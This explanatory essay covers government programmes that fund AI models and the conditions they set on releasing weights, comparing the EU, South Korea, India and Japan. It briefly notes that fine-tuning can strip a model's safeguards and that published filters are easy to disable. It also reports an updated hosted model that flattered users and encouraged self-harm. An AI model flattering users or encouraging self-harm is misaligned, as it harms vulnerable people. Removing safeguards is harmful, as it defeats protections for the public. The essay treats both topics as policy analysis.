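# Requiring subsidised AI models to share their weights: safety consequences and alternatives

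## Weights, safeguards and conditions on public money

A weight-release condition is a term of public support that requires an AI developer to share the trained weights of a model the state has helped pay for. Weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Several governments now support AI training with grants, free computing time or investment, and some of them require or expect the developer to share the result, either with everybody or with the country's own firms. This resembles older arrangements in which a state pays for research and asks that the findings be widely used. But anyone who holds the weights can run, copy and alter the model without the developer's help, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

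### What a holder of the weights can do

A model that writes text or code consists of a very long list of numbers and a much shorter program that combines them with whatever the user types. The numbers determine the model's output. During training, a computer works through many examples and adjusts the numbers until the output comes close to what the developers want.

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025. According to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 gibibytes. The file fits on a memory stick, and the model runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 240 years on one chip. Such a file is very expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy, which makes sharing it both appealing and hard to undo.

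Most people who use AI have hosted access, which means they send a request to a service, the operator's machines run the model, and an answer comes back without the user ever handling the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models whose weights anyone can download, and finally to models whose training data and code are public too. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code private.

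*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes three consequences of publishing a model's weights. Users can customise the model beyond what its developer had in mind. The developer can no longer control or see what they do with it. Users can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital or a bank need not send its records to an outside company. The last two consequences are hard to separate, because running a model privately protects a hospital's records but also hides what a fraudster does with the model.

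The largest open-weight models take a lot of hardware and skill to run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, concludes that the risk of misuse from such models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But it adds that a skilled team can modify a model once and publish the result, which people with no skill can then download.

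The usual way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. The procedure is the same as in the original training, but it needs only a fraction of the money, data and expertise. A firm might fine-tune a general model to draft contracts, take medical notes or handle a language that the developer neglected. The result is a derivative model with its own weights, which its maker can pass on. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning as a service to customers who don't have the weights. The host runs the training, can inspect the examples and keeps the altered weights. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning through such a service can still override a hosted model's safeguards.

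### Two kinds of safeguard

If someone asks a hosted model for help making a toxin, a filter may catch the request before the model receives it. If the filter misses it, the model may refuse, as its developer trained it to do. A second filter may block the answer, and the operator may notice a pattern in the logs and close the account.

The refusal is a model-level safeguard because training put it into the weights, so it goes wherever they go. A gap that the developer deliberately created in the model's knowledge also goes with the weights. OpenAI tried to create one in gpt-oss by filtering hazardous biological material out of the training data. The filters, logs and account bans are system-level safeguards, which consist of software and staff around the model and do not go with the weights. OpenAI tells developers in the gpt-oss model card that in some contexts they will have to add their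 own safeguards to match the "system-level protections" of its hosted products.

Some developers publish filters alongside the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call these filters valuable but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Honest firms will usually leave them on, and the filters still prevent accidents and deter unskilled misusers.

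Model-level safeguards are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can change the weights that encode them. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think a developer can only hope to make this laborious. Much of the safety case for or against release depends on how laborious it is at present, which is an empirical question.

### Why nobody can recall a release

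Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps them closed can still publish them later. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI products. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If a comparable fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to use it, but could not have forced them to.

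Microsoft tried something close to a recall with VibeVoice, a family of text-to-speech models it published on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later, Microsoft announced that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the text-to-speech code from its public page. The day before the removal, a user had uploaded a copy of the largest version's weights elsewhere, and a mirror named *vibevoice-models* lists that copy as its source. The mirror's page describes Microsoft's protections, including the logging of requests, as built into the weights. But logging is done by the software around a model, not by the weights, so whoever runs the copy can leave it out.

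Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the main hosting platforms significantly hinders casual wrongdoers, though motivated ones will find another copy. A developer can make removal harder from the start by releasing the model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server to switch off, as the French company Mistral did with one of its models. Licences that forbid harmful uses give the developer a legal claim against offenders, but the developer has to find them first.

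Releasing weights is irreversible, which is a bigger problem when a funding condition requires release than when a company chooses it, because the company can test the model before deciding. OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss after fine-tuning a copy for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Z.AI likewise held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model until it had finished its safety evaluations. A funding agreement normally comes before training, so an unqualified duty to publish commits the parties to release before anyone can test the model.

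### Subsidies and the conditions attached to them

Trade law defines subsidies broadly. The WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* covers grants, loans, equity, loan guarantees, taxes the state chooses not to collect, and goods or services it provides "other than general infrastructure". The contribution must also confer a benefit, as the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* explains. For an AI developer, the benefit may be cash, a few months on a state supercomputer, a public archive to train on, or capital in return for shares. Lawyers could argue over whether a supercomputer that any researcher may book is general infrastructure, but free computing time is a subsidy in the ordinary sense of the word because it saves the developer money.

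Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, distinguish between responding to a subsidy's incentive and meeting a condition attached to it. A firm that trains a model because a government pays it to is responding to the incentive. A condition requires something further, which the payment does not itself reward and which the firm would normally regard as a cost. Requiring the firm to give rivals the weights is a clear example.

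Entry rules are harder to classify as eligibility criteria or conditions. Limiting a fund to small firms sets an eligibility criterion, since no firm will shrink in order to apply. Limiting it to developers that publish their weights works as a condition if it leads a firm to publish weights it would otherwise have kept private. If a laboratory would have published its weights anyway, the state gets no additional openness from the rule.

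Several other arrangements can put weights into more hands, or give the state a say over them, without being weight-release conditions:

- **Voluntary open release.** OpenAI published gpt-oss by its own choice and could have chosen otherwise. No funder had a claim on the weights.
- **Procurement contract.** The state buys a model or a service for its own use and gets what the contract lists, perhaps including a copy of the file. The supplier owes nothing to the public or to other firms. A purchase contract can include a duty to publish, however, and Mazzucato and Rodrik count procurement among the benefits to which a state can attach conditions.
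- **Compulsory licence.** The state orders the owner of a protected invention to let others use it, usually for a fee, whether or not public money went into it. The owner never agreed to this. Such a licence would also do little for AI on its own, because a patent discloses the invention whereas permission to use secret weights does not deliver the file.
- **State shareholding.** Shares bring votes and dividends. A government with a large stake might press the company to publish, but ownership of shares does not by itself put the weights in anyone else's hands.

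### Where the condition fits in industrial policy

Mazzucato and Rodrik sort conditions first by the behaviour they target. Access conditions secure fair and affordable use of the resulting product. Others direct the firm towards a social goal, require it to share profits, or require it to reinvest them. A requirement to release weights belongs in the access category. Mazzucato and Rodrik place only one of the ten programmes they compare in that category, the British government's support for the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, which came with a commitment to supply doses without profit during the pandemic. The analogy is limited because anyone who receives a model's weights can copy and modify them, which a patient cannot do with a dose of vaccine.

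Israel's support for industrial research is a closer parallel. Firms that take the grants must manufacture in Israel and may not transfer the resulting know-how to third parties. Under the Magnet programme, which pays 66 per cent of the approved research budget of consortia of firms and universities, members must also offer the resulting products or services to any interested local party, at prices that do not exploit a monopoly. These rules contain know-how while spreading products, but with AI weights the product and a good part of the know-how are the same file. A government that wants domestic-only release, meaning the weights go to its own firms but not to the public, therefore has to both spread and contain that file. Luuk Schmitz, in neiscenter's *Industrial Policy Conditionality*, calls rules that limit who takes part and where intellectual property can go "geopolitical conditions",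 and warns that they may alienate allies or fragment supply chains.

Mazzucato and Rodrik's scheme also classifies conditions by whether terms are fixed or negotiable, how the parties share risks and rewards, and whether anyone can measure compliance. The first and last matter a good deal for weights. A fixed duty to publish can't be changed in response to later test results, while a negotiable one lets the developer plead danger when its real worry is competition. Venugopalan, discussing the 2026 journal version of the paper for the Harvard Kennedy School, finds that conditions work when they are clear, monitorable and enforced. Anyone can monitor a duty to publish by checking whether the download works, but a duty to keep weights inside a country is hard to monitor because a secret copy leaves the original in place.

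### Four forms of the condition

An invented case shows how much the wording of a funding condition matters. Larkfield, a developer in a mid-sized country, receives free computing time on the national supercomputer and uses it to train a language model, Heron. It trains Heron to refuse dangerous requests and offers it to customers through a service with filters and logs. Five other domestic firms belong to the consortium that won the funding, but Pell, a small domestic maker of hospital software, is not a member.

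| Form of the condition | Who holds Heron's weights | Whose filters and logs apply | Can Larkfield withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication to all | Anyone who downloads them, at home or abroad | Each user's own, if any | No |
| Release to domestic firms | Larkfield and every domestic firm that qualifies | Each firm's own, perhaps to a standard in the contract | It can demand deletion but cannot confirm it |
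| Sharing inside the consortium | Larkfield and the five other members | Each member's own | As above, but with five known parties |
| Hosted access for domestic firms | Larkfield alone | Larkfield's | Yes |

If Heron's weights are published, Pell downloads them on the first day and fine-tunes the model on patient notes inside a hospital, without needing permission. Larkfield's foreign competitors get the weights that day too, as does anyone who wants to remove the model's refusals. The government, which paid for the computing time, has no better access than any of these users.

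If the condition requires release to domestic firms, Pell has to prove that it qualifies and agree in writing not to pass the weights on. Larkfield then knows who received the weights, but not what the recipients do with them. But Pell's customers want software that runs on their own machines, so Pell has to send the weights to every hospital that buys it. The contract must specify whether a hospital counts as a domestic firm, and whether the local subsidiary of a foreign company does.

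If the weights are shared only within the consortium, Pell does not get them. The five members can fine-tune Heron as they please, but Pell can buy only what they choose to sell, unless the agreement contains something like the Magnet rule on fair offers to local parties. Six copies are easier to track than several hundred, but the public money then mainly benefits firms that were organised enough to join the bid.

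Hosted access lets the country's firms use the model without receiving its weights. It is not strictly a weight-release condition, but it belongs in the comparison because the state is asking for much the same return. Pell gets an account, and the funding agreement can fix the price and require Larkfield to serve Pell. Larkfield's filters keep working, and it can repair a fault for every customer at once. However, Pell depends on Larkfield. It has to send patient notes to Larkfield's machines, can fine-tune the model only if Larkfield offers that, and has no copy to fall back on if Larkfield fails or drops the model.

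## What governments require of the models they pay for

The Larkfield example assumed a funding agreement with a clear clause about weights, but real programmes are vaguer. A government can write a duty to share into the contract, then stop payment or go to court if the developer withholds the weights. It can also favour open proposals when it chooses among applicants, but a promise that helped a developer win may not bind the developer afterwards. Often the only public evidence is a remark by an official that the models will be open, or by a founder that the company means to open them. The models may well be released, but the funder can't enforce such remarks. A developer that has only made a promise can hold back a dangerous model, but it can also hold back a harmless one that it would rather sell.

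The European Union, South Korea, India and Japan have all put public money or computing power into large models, and all have announced that others will be able to use the results. They differ in who will get the weights and in how much the subsidised developers have committed to.

### The European Union

In February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, opened a contest called the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. Its single winner receives up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year, with some support services.

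*AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), a notice from the Italian supercomputing centre CINECA, sets out the requirements. The model must have at least 400 billion parameters, or weights, and a modular design, such as one that uses only part of the network for each input. It must also comply fully with the EU's AI Act and with open science principles, "including open weights and architecture", so a developer that intends to keep its weights private can't meet the terms of the contest. None of the other governments has announced a clearer condition on releasing weights.

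The entry rules require a private company to lead the bid, and industrial applicants must have their seat in the EU, be under EU control and have already built models of more than 100 billion parameters. The rules don't limit who may obtain the finished model. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) describes the expected users as public authorities, scientists and businesses "across Europe", but if the weights are open in the usual sense, companies in the United States or China can download them on the same day as European ones.

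The winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The Commission promises that the model will cover all 24 official EU languages and be openly available.

Requiring a developer to release a model's weights does not determine what users may do with them. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, give the example of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone can download it, but a business that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering it to customers. A similar licence on EUROPA's model would satisfy a requirement that covered only the release of weights, but the largest hosts could not offer the model without a separate agreement. The CINECA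 notice and the Commission's two announcements include no licence or release date. The notice refers applicants to a separate guide for the detailed rules.

### South Korea

South Korea runs its scheme as a tournament. The government announced its "independent AI foundation model" project in June 2025. A foundation model is a large general model that other developers adapt to particular jobs. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The ministry reviews the teams roughly every six months, drops the weakest and moves their resources to the rest. Naver and NC AI left after the first round, and Motif Technologies, a late entrant, left after the second in August 2026. Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research went through to the next stage.

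The government's help comes mostly in kind. According to Kan and colleagues, for the first round it rented computing power from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams, equal to about 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It spent about $45 million on data, most of it on books, news articles and broadcasts for all the teams to share, and gave each team about $2 million to buy its own data. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the government's total budget for the project at about $350 million. The three remaining teams will get more chips of a newer type, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Selects Upstage, SK Telecom, and LG AI* (2026).

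Openness was part of the plan from the start, though at first only as an aspiration. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said at his confirmation hearing in July 2025 that the project should create an open environment for startups, small firms and universities. The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development* reported his remark, and also that the government's selection criteria would include the models' openness as well as their performance.

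When the ministry announced the five teams, it said they had proposed "high-level open-source policies" that would let other companies use the models commercially, according to The Korea Times' report *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*. This permission matters because some developers publish weights for research only, and a startup can't build a product on such a model. But the ministry was describing the teams' proposals. If each team wrote its own policy, the licences may differ, and it is unclear from the statement whether a team could tighten its terms later.

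Kan and colleagues go further, writing that the competition requires the teams to open-source all of the technical components. If that is right, Korea has a binding release condition, and a broad one, since "technical components" could cover training code as well as weights. It presumably doesn't cover the broadcasts the government bought for training, unless the broadcasters agreed to let the teams publish them. The claim is a passing remark in an industry newsletter, so it is weak evidence of a rule's exact wording. However, the teams have behaved as if the rule existed. All four then in the competition published their newest models in July 2026.

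The scoring gives a team less reason to choose a liberal licence. In each of the two rounds so far, benchmark tests counted for 40 points, a panel of experts for 35 and user trials for 25. The experts assess, among other things, a team's effect on the wider ecosystem, where a liberal licence might help, but Kan and colleagues complain that the method is opaque. In explaining why it kept the three remaining teams, the ministry mostly cited performance, large-scale use, domestic chips and international partnerships, and did not mention licences.

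The ministry has been strict about a different condition, that the teams train their models from scratch. Naver had taken two components from Qwen, a family of open-weight models by the Chinese company Alibaba. These components convert images and sound into a form Naver's language model can use. The ministry disqualified Naver, even though it argued that it had its own components and could swap them in at any time. The ministry had clarified only after the teams submitted their models that they could borrow a foreign design but had to train every part themselves, starting from fresh weights. So the Korean government does enforce conditions on these models, even ones it has stated late, but there is no comparable case yet of a team that refused to publish.

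### India

The evidence on India consists largely of statements. The IndiaAI Mission, a $1.2 billion programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024, gives selected developers money and access to chips. Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, won the largest single award of the first phase, 98.68 crore rupees (about 987 million) towards the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a briefing from the government's press office, puts Sarvam's total financial and computing support by February 2026 at 246.72 crore rupees and lists the company as one of 12 organisations selected to build Indian foundation models.

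In 2025 the head of the IndiaAI Mission, Abhishek Singh, told a meeting on open-source software that the language models it sponsors would be publicly available. Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan announced that the company would release its models under permissive licences, which let anyone use, change and sell the software with few conditions. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* reported both statements, and said that Sarvam made its own after Paras Chopra, the founder of the software company Wingify, asked in public why privately funded startups were giving their models away while Sarvam, with taxpayers' money, kept its work closed.

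Sarvam's other co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, replied that the mission had provided computing time in exchange for equity, and he pointed to Sarvam's pledges to build uses in the public interest and to lower the cost of running models in India. He does not seem to have said that Sarvam was already obliged to publish its weights, which would have been the obvious answer to Chopra if it were true. This is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that Sarvam initially chose to publish them under pressure, not because the award required it.

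The exchange for equity also complicates the claim that the public has paid and should get the weights in return. A state that receives shares in Sarvam already gets something back. It also gains an interest in Sarvam's profits, which free weights could reduce by letting competitors host the same model. In its briefing, the PIB praises Sarvam for strengthening the open-source ecosystem but includes no licence or duty to publish.

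### Japan and the Noetra project

Japan's largest programme comes closest to domestic-only release. The industry ministry, METI, is paying for a five-year project to build a model that Japanese firms can use in robots and factories. The model is meant to work with text, images, sound and video, and eventually with the physical properties of objects. NEDO, the state agency for industrial research, manages the project. In June 2026 METI announced that Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank and others, would do the work with support from the national research institute AIST. Noetra has 44 investors, including Sony, NEC and Honda.

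Japan's subsidies are much larger than Korea's or India's. The ministry will provide 387.3 billion yen, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* describes that as roughly the first year's share of a total that may reach 1 trillion yen.

NEDO's basic plan for the project, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, sets the goal of providing trained weights widely to businesses in Japan that develop or use AI models. Its call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), repeats this goal. METI's evaluation plan, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), sets a target of providing the weights of at least one model in every fiscal year from 2026 to 2030. The ministry also aims for 80 per cent of the state-supported firms that put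 AI into robots and machinery to be using the model by fiscal 2030, either to generate training data or as the basis for their own specialised models.

These are goals of the programme and not yet duties of the company, but NEDO can put strong pressure on the company to meet them. Outside experts will review the project every year and test the performance of the model whose weights are to be released, and NEDO will then decide whether to continue. A contractor that produced a good model but withheld its weights would risk losing several hundred billion yen.

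It is less clear who counts as a business in Japan, because neither the plan nor the call defines the term. A foreign company's Japanese subsidiary might qualify, and a university might or might not. Neither document forbids Noetra to give the weights to anyone else. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, a one-page summary of the winning proposal, says Noetra will publish the weights "domestically" (国内に公開) during the project, with some management of the publication in the interest of transparency and the public. In their joint announcement, Noetra and its main investors promise only to make the models available "externally", in stages. A Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), says the company promises to open the models widely to Japanese firms within the limits of the revised Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.

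That Act is the firmest barrier to foreign access in the call for proposals. Anyone who wants to give controlled technology to a person abroad, or to a resident under strong foreign influence, needs the minister's permission first. This includes sending a file, handing over a memory stick or teaching a seminar. Some uncontrolled technology also needs a permit if there is a risk of military use. NEDO can cancel all or part of the contract over a violation. But these general Japanese export control rules apply with or without public money, and the call does not settle whether they cover Noetra's weights.

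### The Japanese contract

Japan has published the binding special contract terms, dated 15 May 2026, for the part of the project that builds the model. Japanese firms that do research under state contracts may normally keep the resulting intellectual property, under a rule modelled on America's Bayh-Dole Act. NEDO does not apply that rule to this part of the project. It says in the call that the model should serve as infrastructure for a wide range of businesses in Japan and that no single company should have a monopoly on it. AIST's more exploratory research stays under the usual rule.

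NEDO's contract terms, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業に関する特別約款（開発枠用）* (2026), require the contractor to transfer its patents and similar rights to the agency free of charge. The contractor also transfers the copyright in programs, databases, manuals and any work meant for licensing to third parties. To use its own inventions, the contractor must then apply to NEDO for a licence, which NEDO grants if the plan is good for the economy and the applicant has the skill and money to carry it out. For know-how, the applicant must also be able to keep it secret.

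These terms do not use the word "weights", so lawyers would have to decide whether a list of trained numbers is a program, a database, know-how or none of these. The classification matters because know-how passes to NEDO only after the agency has consulted the contractor and designated the know-how. Owning the rights doesn't necessarily give NEDO the file, because a contractor reporting a copyrighted work may send an electronic copy or just a document with the title, date and author. The terms set out in detail how the contractor obtains a licence, but they contain no procedure for an ordinary Japanese manufacturer that wants to download the model.

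The terms even let the company whose staff made an invention, or another party that the company names, ask for a priority licence, during which NEDO will not license the same right to anyone new. The licence normally lasts up to five years, or longer if the holder needs more time to recover its investment. NEDO can refuse a request if it gives reasons, and it probably would refuse one that covered the whole model, given why it took the rights. But the contract alone does not guarantee the wide sharing that the programme is for. That depends on how NEDO uses its rights and on the yearly reviews.

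The arrangement also falls between a subsidy and a purchase. NEDO commissioned the model instead of subsidising a company's own project because it doubted that any private Japanese firm could afford the chips alone, and because it wanted the result to support industry in general. An agency that commissions a model can claim ownership more easily than one that contributes to somebody else's costs. Commissioning may therefore be the more useful legal form for a government that wants control over the terms of release, including the power to delay it.

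### GENIAC, a scheme without a release duty

Japan's earlier scheme, GENIAC, has helped cover developers' computing costs since February 2024 and lets developers decide whether to publish their models. METI's rules for the 2025 round required applicants to propose developing a foundation model, either new or adapted from an existing one. Applicants could also claim the cost of building tools and interfaces around the model, and the computing cost of letting outsiders try it free of charge.

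The trial was optional. An applicant that offered one got credit for a clearer path to practical use, while METI judged the others more on novelty and technical ambition. Hosted access is enough for a trial, so a company could take the support, keep its weights private and still earn that credit.

Disclosure therefore varied by project. NEDO's *ポスト5G情報通信システムの開発* lists the projects it funded under the wider research programme that includes GENIAC. One project title describes an "open" language model of GPT-3's class with strong Japanese, and another describes a public model for a range of Japanese-language abilities. Other projects are for pharmaceutical work, animation, self-driving cars or processing business forms, and their titles do not mention publication. Varying disclosure in this way seems reasonable when, for example, a drug company's model is trained on records the company would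 never publish.

### Safety tests before release

The public documents cover performance in far more detail than safety. Under the plan, the outside experts in NEDO's yearly review will assess the model's performance and developments elsewhere in the field. Because they will already be examining the model and can stop the project, the review could in principle include a safety test too. The call asks applicants how they will prevent leaks of technology, avoid infringing other people's rights and handle risks to their data, computing supply and technical progress. These questions protect the project and the country's lead, but the selection criteria do not include whether a stranger could use the finished model to cause harm. METI's target of one release a year may also add some pressure, because a fault found in the last weeks of a fiscal year would force a choice between fixing it and releasing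 on time.

South Korea has an agency for such tests, the AI Safety Institute. The science ministry told Money Today, for its article *Can't verify safety before launch?*, that by early August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models but had seen none of them before release. Its evaluations cover offensive cyber abilities, so it can evidently test for dangerous skills, but it had no legal or institutional channel for receiving models in advance. The national teams therefore published their four models in July without the institute testing them first, even though the state had lent chips or paid for data to make them. The ministry did not answer when the newspaper asked whether it would introduce advance testing.

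The ministry defended itself by noting that few governments publish their evaluations of commercial models. Britain had published only two, jointly with the United States, and Japan, the EU and several others had published none. Korea's institute had published results for Kanana, a model by the technology company Kakao. Publication helps users choose a model, but it does not ensure that developers of open weights get test results before release, when they can still act on them. Kakao is also an odd example because the ministry had rejected its application to the national project.

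Money Today contrasts Korea with Britain and the United States. Britain's institute received an OpenAI model before release and had it attack a simulated company network with 32 stages. In two of ten attempts, the model completed the attack, which would take a security expert about 20 hours. In the United States, five large companies take part in government tests before release. In August 2026, the White House and the industry discussed a plan for companies to give government testers up to 30 days with the most advanced closed models. But they also discussed exempting open-weight models, whose release nobody can undo.

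The EU is a partial exception. Its contest requires compliance with the AI Act, which obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, including through adversarial tests. EUROPA's model may well be large enough for this duty to apply. But the duty comes from a general law and would apply to Domyn even without the prize. The CINECA notice lists both open weights and compliance with the Act, but does not specify what the winner should do if the tests suggest that publishing the weights would be unsafe.

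The most informative check on a model whose weights will be public is a tampering evaluation, which tests what the model will do after someone has changed its weights to remove its safeguards or add abilities. OpenAI voluntarily ran one on gpt-oss. The Japanese plan, call and contract terms do not require one, and no such requirement appears in the EU's or India's announcements. A funded developer can still run one, but it would have to find the time and money itself and hope that its funder accepted a delay.

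| Programme | Public support | What recipients share, and with whom | Basis of the commitment | Licence | Safety test before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year | Weights and architecture, with the public | Requirement of the contest | None named in the announcements | No special test; the AI Act applies |
| South Korea, independent foundation model project | Chips, data and hiring money; about $350 million in all | Models, with the public; reportedly all technical components | Selection criterion, teams' proposals and a reported rule | Commercial use allowed, according to the ministry | None by the AI Safety Institute as of August 2026 |
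| India, IndiaAI Mission (Sarvam) | 246.72 crore rupees in money and computing, partly or wholly for equity | Language models, with the public | Official's statement and company's promise | "Permissive" | None in the announcements |
| Japan, Noetra project | 387.3 billion yen at first, perhaps 1 trillion in all | Weights of at least one model a year, with businesses in Japan | Programme goal, backed by yearly reviews and NEDO's ownership of the rights | NEDO decides; exclusive licences possible | None in the plan, call or special terms; reviews cover performance |
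| Japan, GENIAC (2025 round) | Part of the cost of computing and data | Nothing compulsory; credit for a free trial | Selection criterion | Developer's choice | No release duty to attach one to |

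## The argument for making release a condition of the money

The case for a release condition combines five claims. People who pay for a model should be able to use it. Release helps firms that could not train a model themselves, protects a country against losing access to foreign models, and lets outsiders check for flaws. Without a condition, a subsidised developer may close its model and keep the profit. Few people defend all five claims, and some who favour open models don't want a condition.

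### The public paid for it

When the Indian government picked Sarvam for its first national model, Pradeep asked in *Should Sarvam AI open-source its models after getting government support?* whether the use of taxpayers' money made it fair to expect an open model. *Europe and Open Source AI* (Baker, 2026) proposes that the EU fund only those model projects that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The definition calls for the weights and a detailed description of the training data, though not the data itself. Projects that disclose more would get more money and computing time. Mitchell Baker co-founded the Mozilla project, which makes the open-source Firefox browser, and led it for more than 25 years, so she is recommending the method that her own organisation uses.

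Taxpayers can benefit from a model they funded without having its weights. Those who fund a railway expect to ride on it at a fair price, and most taxpayers would get more out of a cheap account with a hosted model than out of weights they can't run. Publishing the weights also benefits foreign competitors, who paid nothing toward the model.

The usual reply is that the operator can end an account whenever it wants. Tan, Vincent and colleagues argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) that being able to use a chatbot today does not ensure a trustworthy, auditable system tomorrow. They do not think published weights solve the problem, and want public bodies to host and maintain models as well. Tan belongs to the Public AI Network, which promotes this kind of provision. Their argument is a good reason to demand dependable terms of use, but it does not settle whether those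 terms must include the weights.

### Help for firms that could not train a model

Very few firms can afford to train a large model, but many can adapt one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) predicts that most of the economic value of AI will come from adapting models and building them into existing industries, and argues that open models make this cheaper to try. Ukraine, for example, is fine-tuning Google's open-weight Gemma to make its national language model.

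Airbnb shows how much a company can do with weights it did not pay for. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of a congressional investigation, the company runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on an American provider's machines. These versions include an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb has not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one.

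Airbnb can afford engineers and rented chips, but a small firm may not be able to. Tan and colleagues call weights "inert" until somebody supplies the hardware, further training and software to make them useful. The EU's contest requires a model of at least 400 billion weights. A model of that size, compressed as tightly as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, would take up about 208 gibibytes and need at least three data-centre chips of 80 gigabytes each. A firm with a few hundred requests a day would leave those chips idle most of the time. It would also need staff to look after them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* reports that Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each vacancy in advanced AI engineering.

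A small firm can benefit from release without running the model itself. Once the weights are public, several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price, if the licence lets them sell access. So release may help small firms mainly by making hosted access cheaper.

Good open-weight models already exist, which weakens the argument further. A firm that can download Qwen for free gains only from whatever the subsidised model does better. The Tony Blair Institute supports openness but thinks building national models from scratch is often an inefficient use of public money, because they soon fall behind. The benefit is clearer where the market has not met a need. Tan and colleagues mention GPT-SW3, which its Swedish developers trained because ChatGPT performed poorly in the Nordic languages.

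Some companies have a commercial reason to want more open models. Tan and colleagues point out that Meta and similar companies would gain if the state paid to run open models, because lower running costs leave more profit for whoever makes the applications. The Centre for Future Generations says Meta's interest is in making AI capabilities cheap to undercut its closed competitors, while keeping its own most advanced systems private. Mistral also publishes some models and sells others. According to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *China blows past America on AI* (2026), Silicon Valley mostly objected when American politicians considered banning or limiting open-weight models in July 2026.

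### Losing access to foreign models

In June 2026 a US government order showed how suddenly customers can lose a hosted model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the order came from the Commerce Department.

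Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American organisations, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to government-approved customers.

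Baker uses the episode to argue that Europe needs open models, because others can grant and withdraw Europe's access to the best closed ones. She also cites a Reuters report that China was considering limits of its own.

A foreign government can't delete weights from a company's own machines, so having a copy does protect against this kind of order. But it's less clear that the weights have to come from a subsidised domestic developer. Foreign open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 were already available, and anyone who had downloaded one could have kept using it. The American order also did not apply to a domestic developer's model, so the developer could have kept serving customers from its own machines without sharing the weights.

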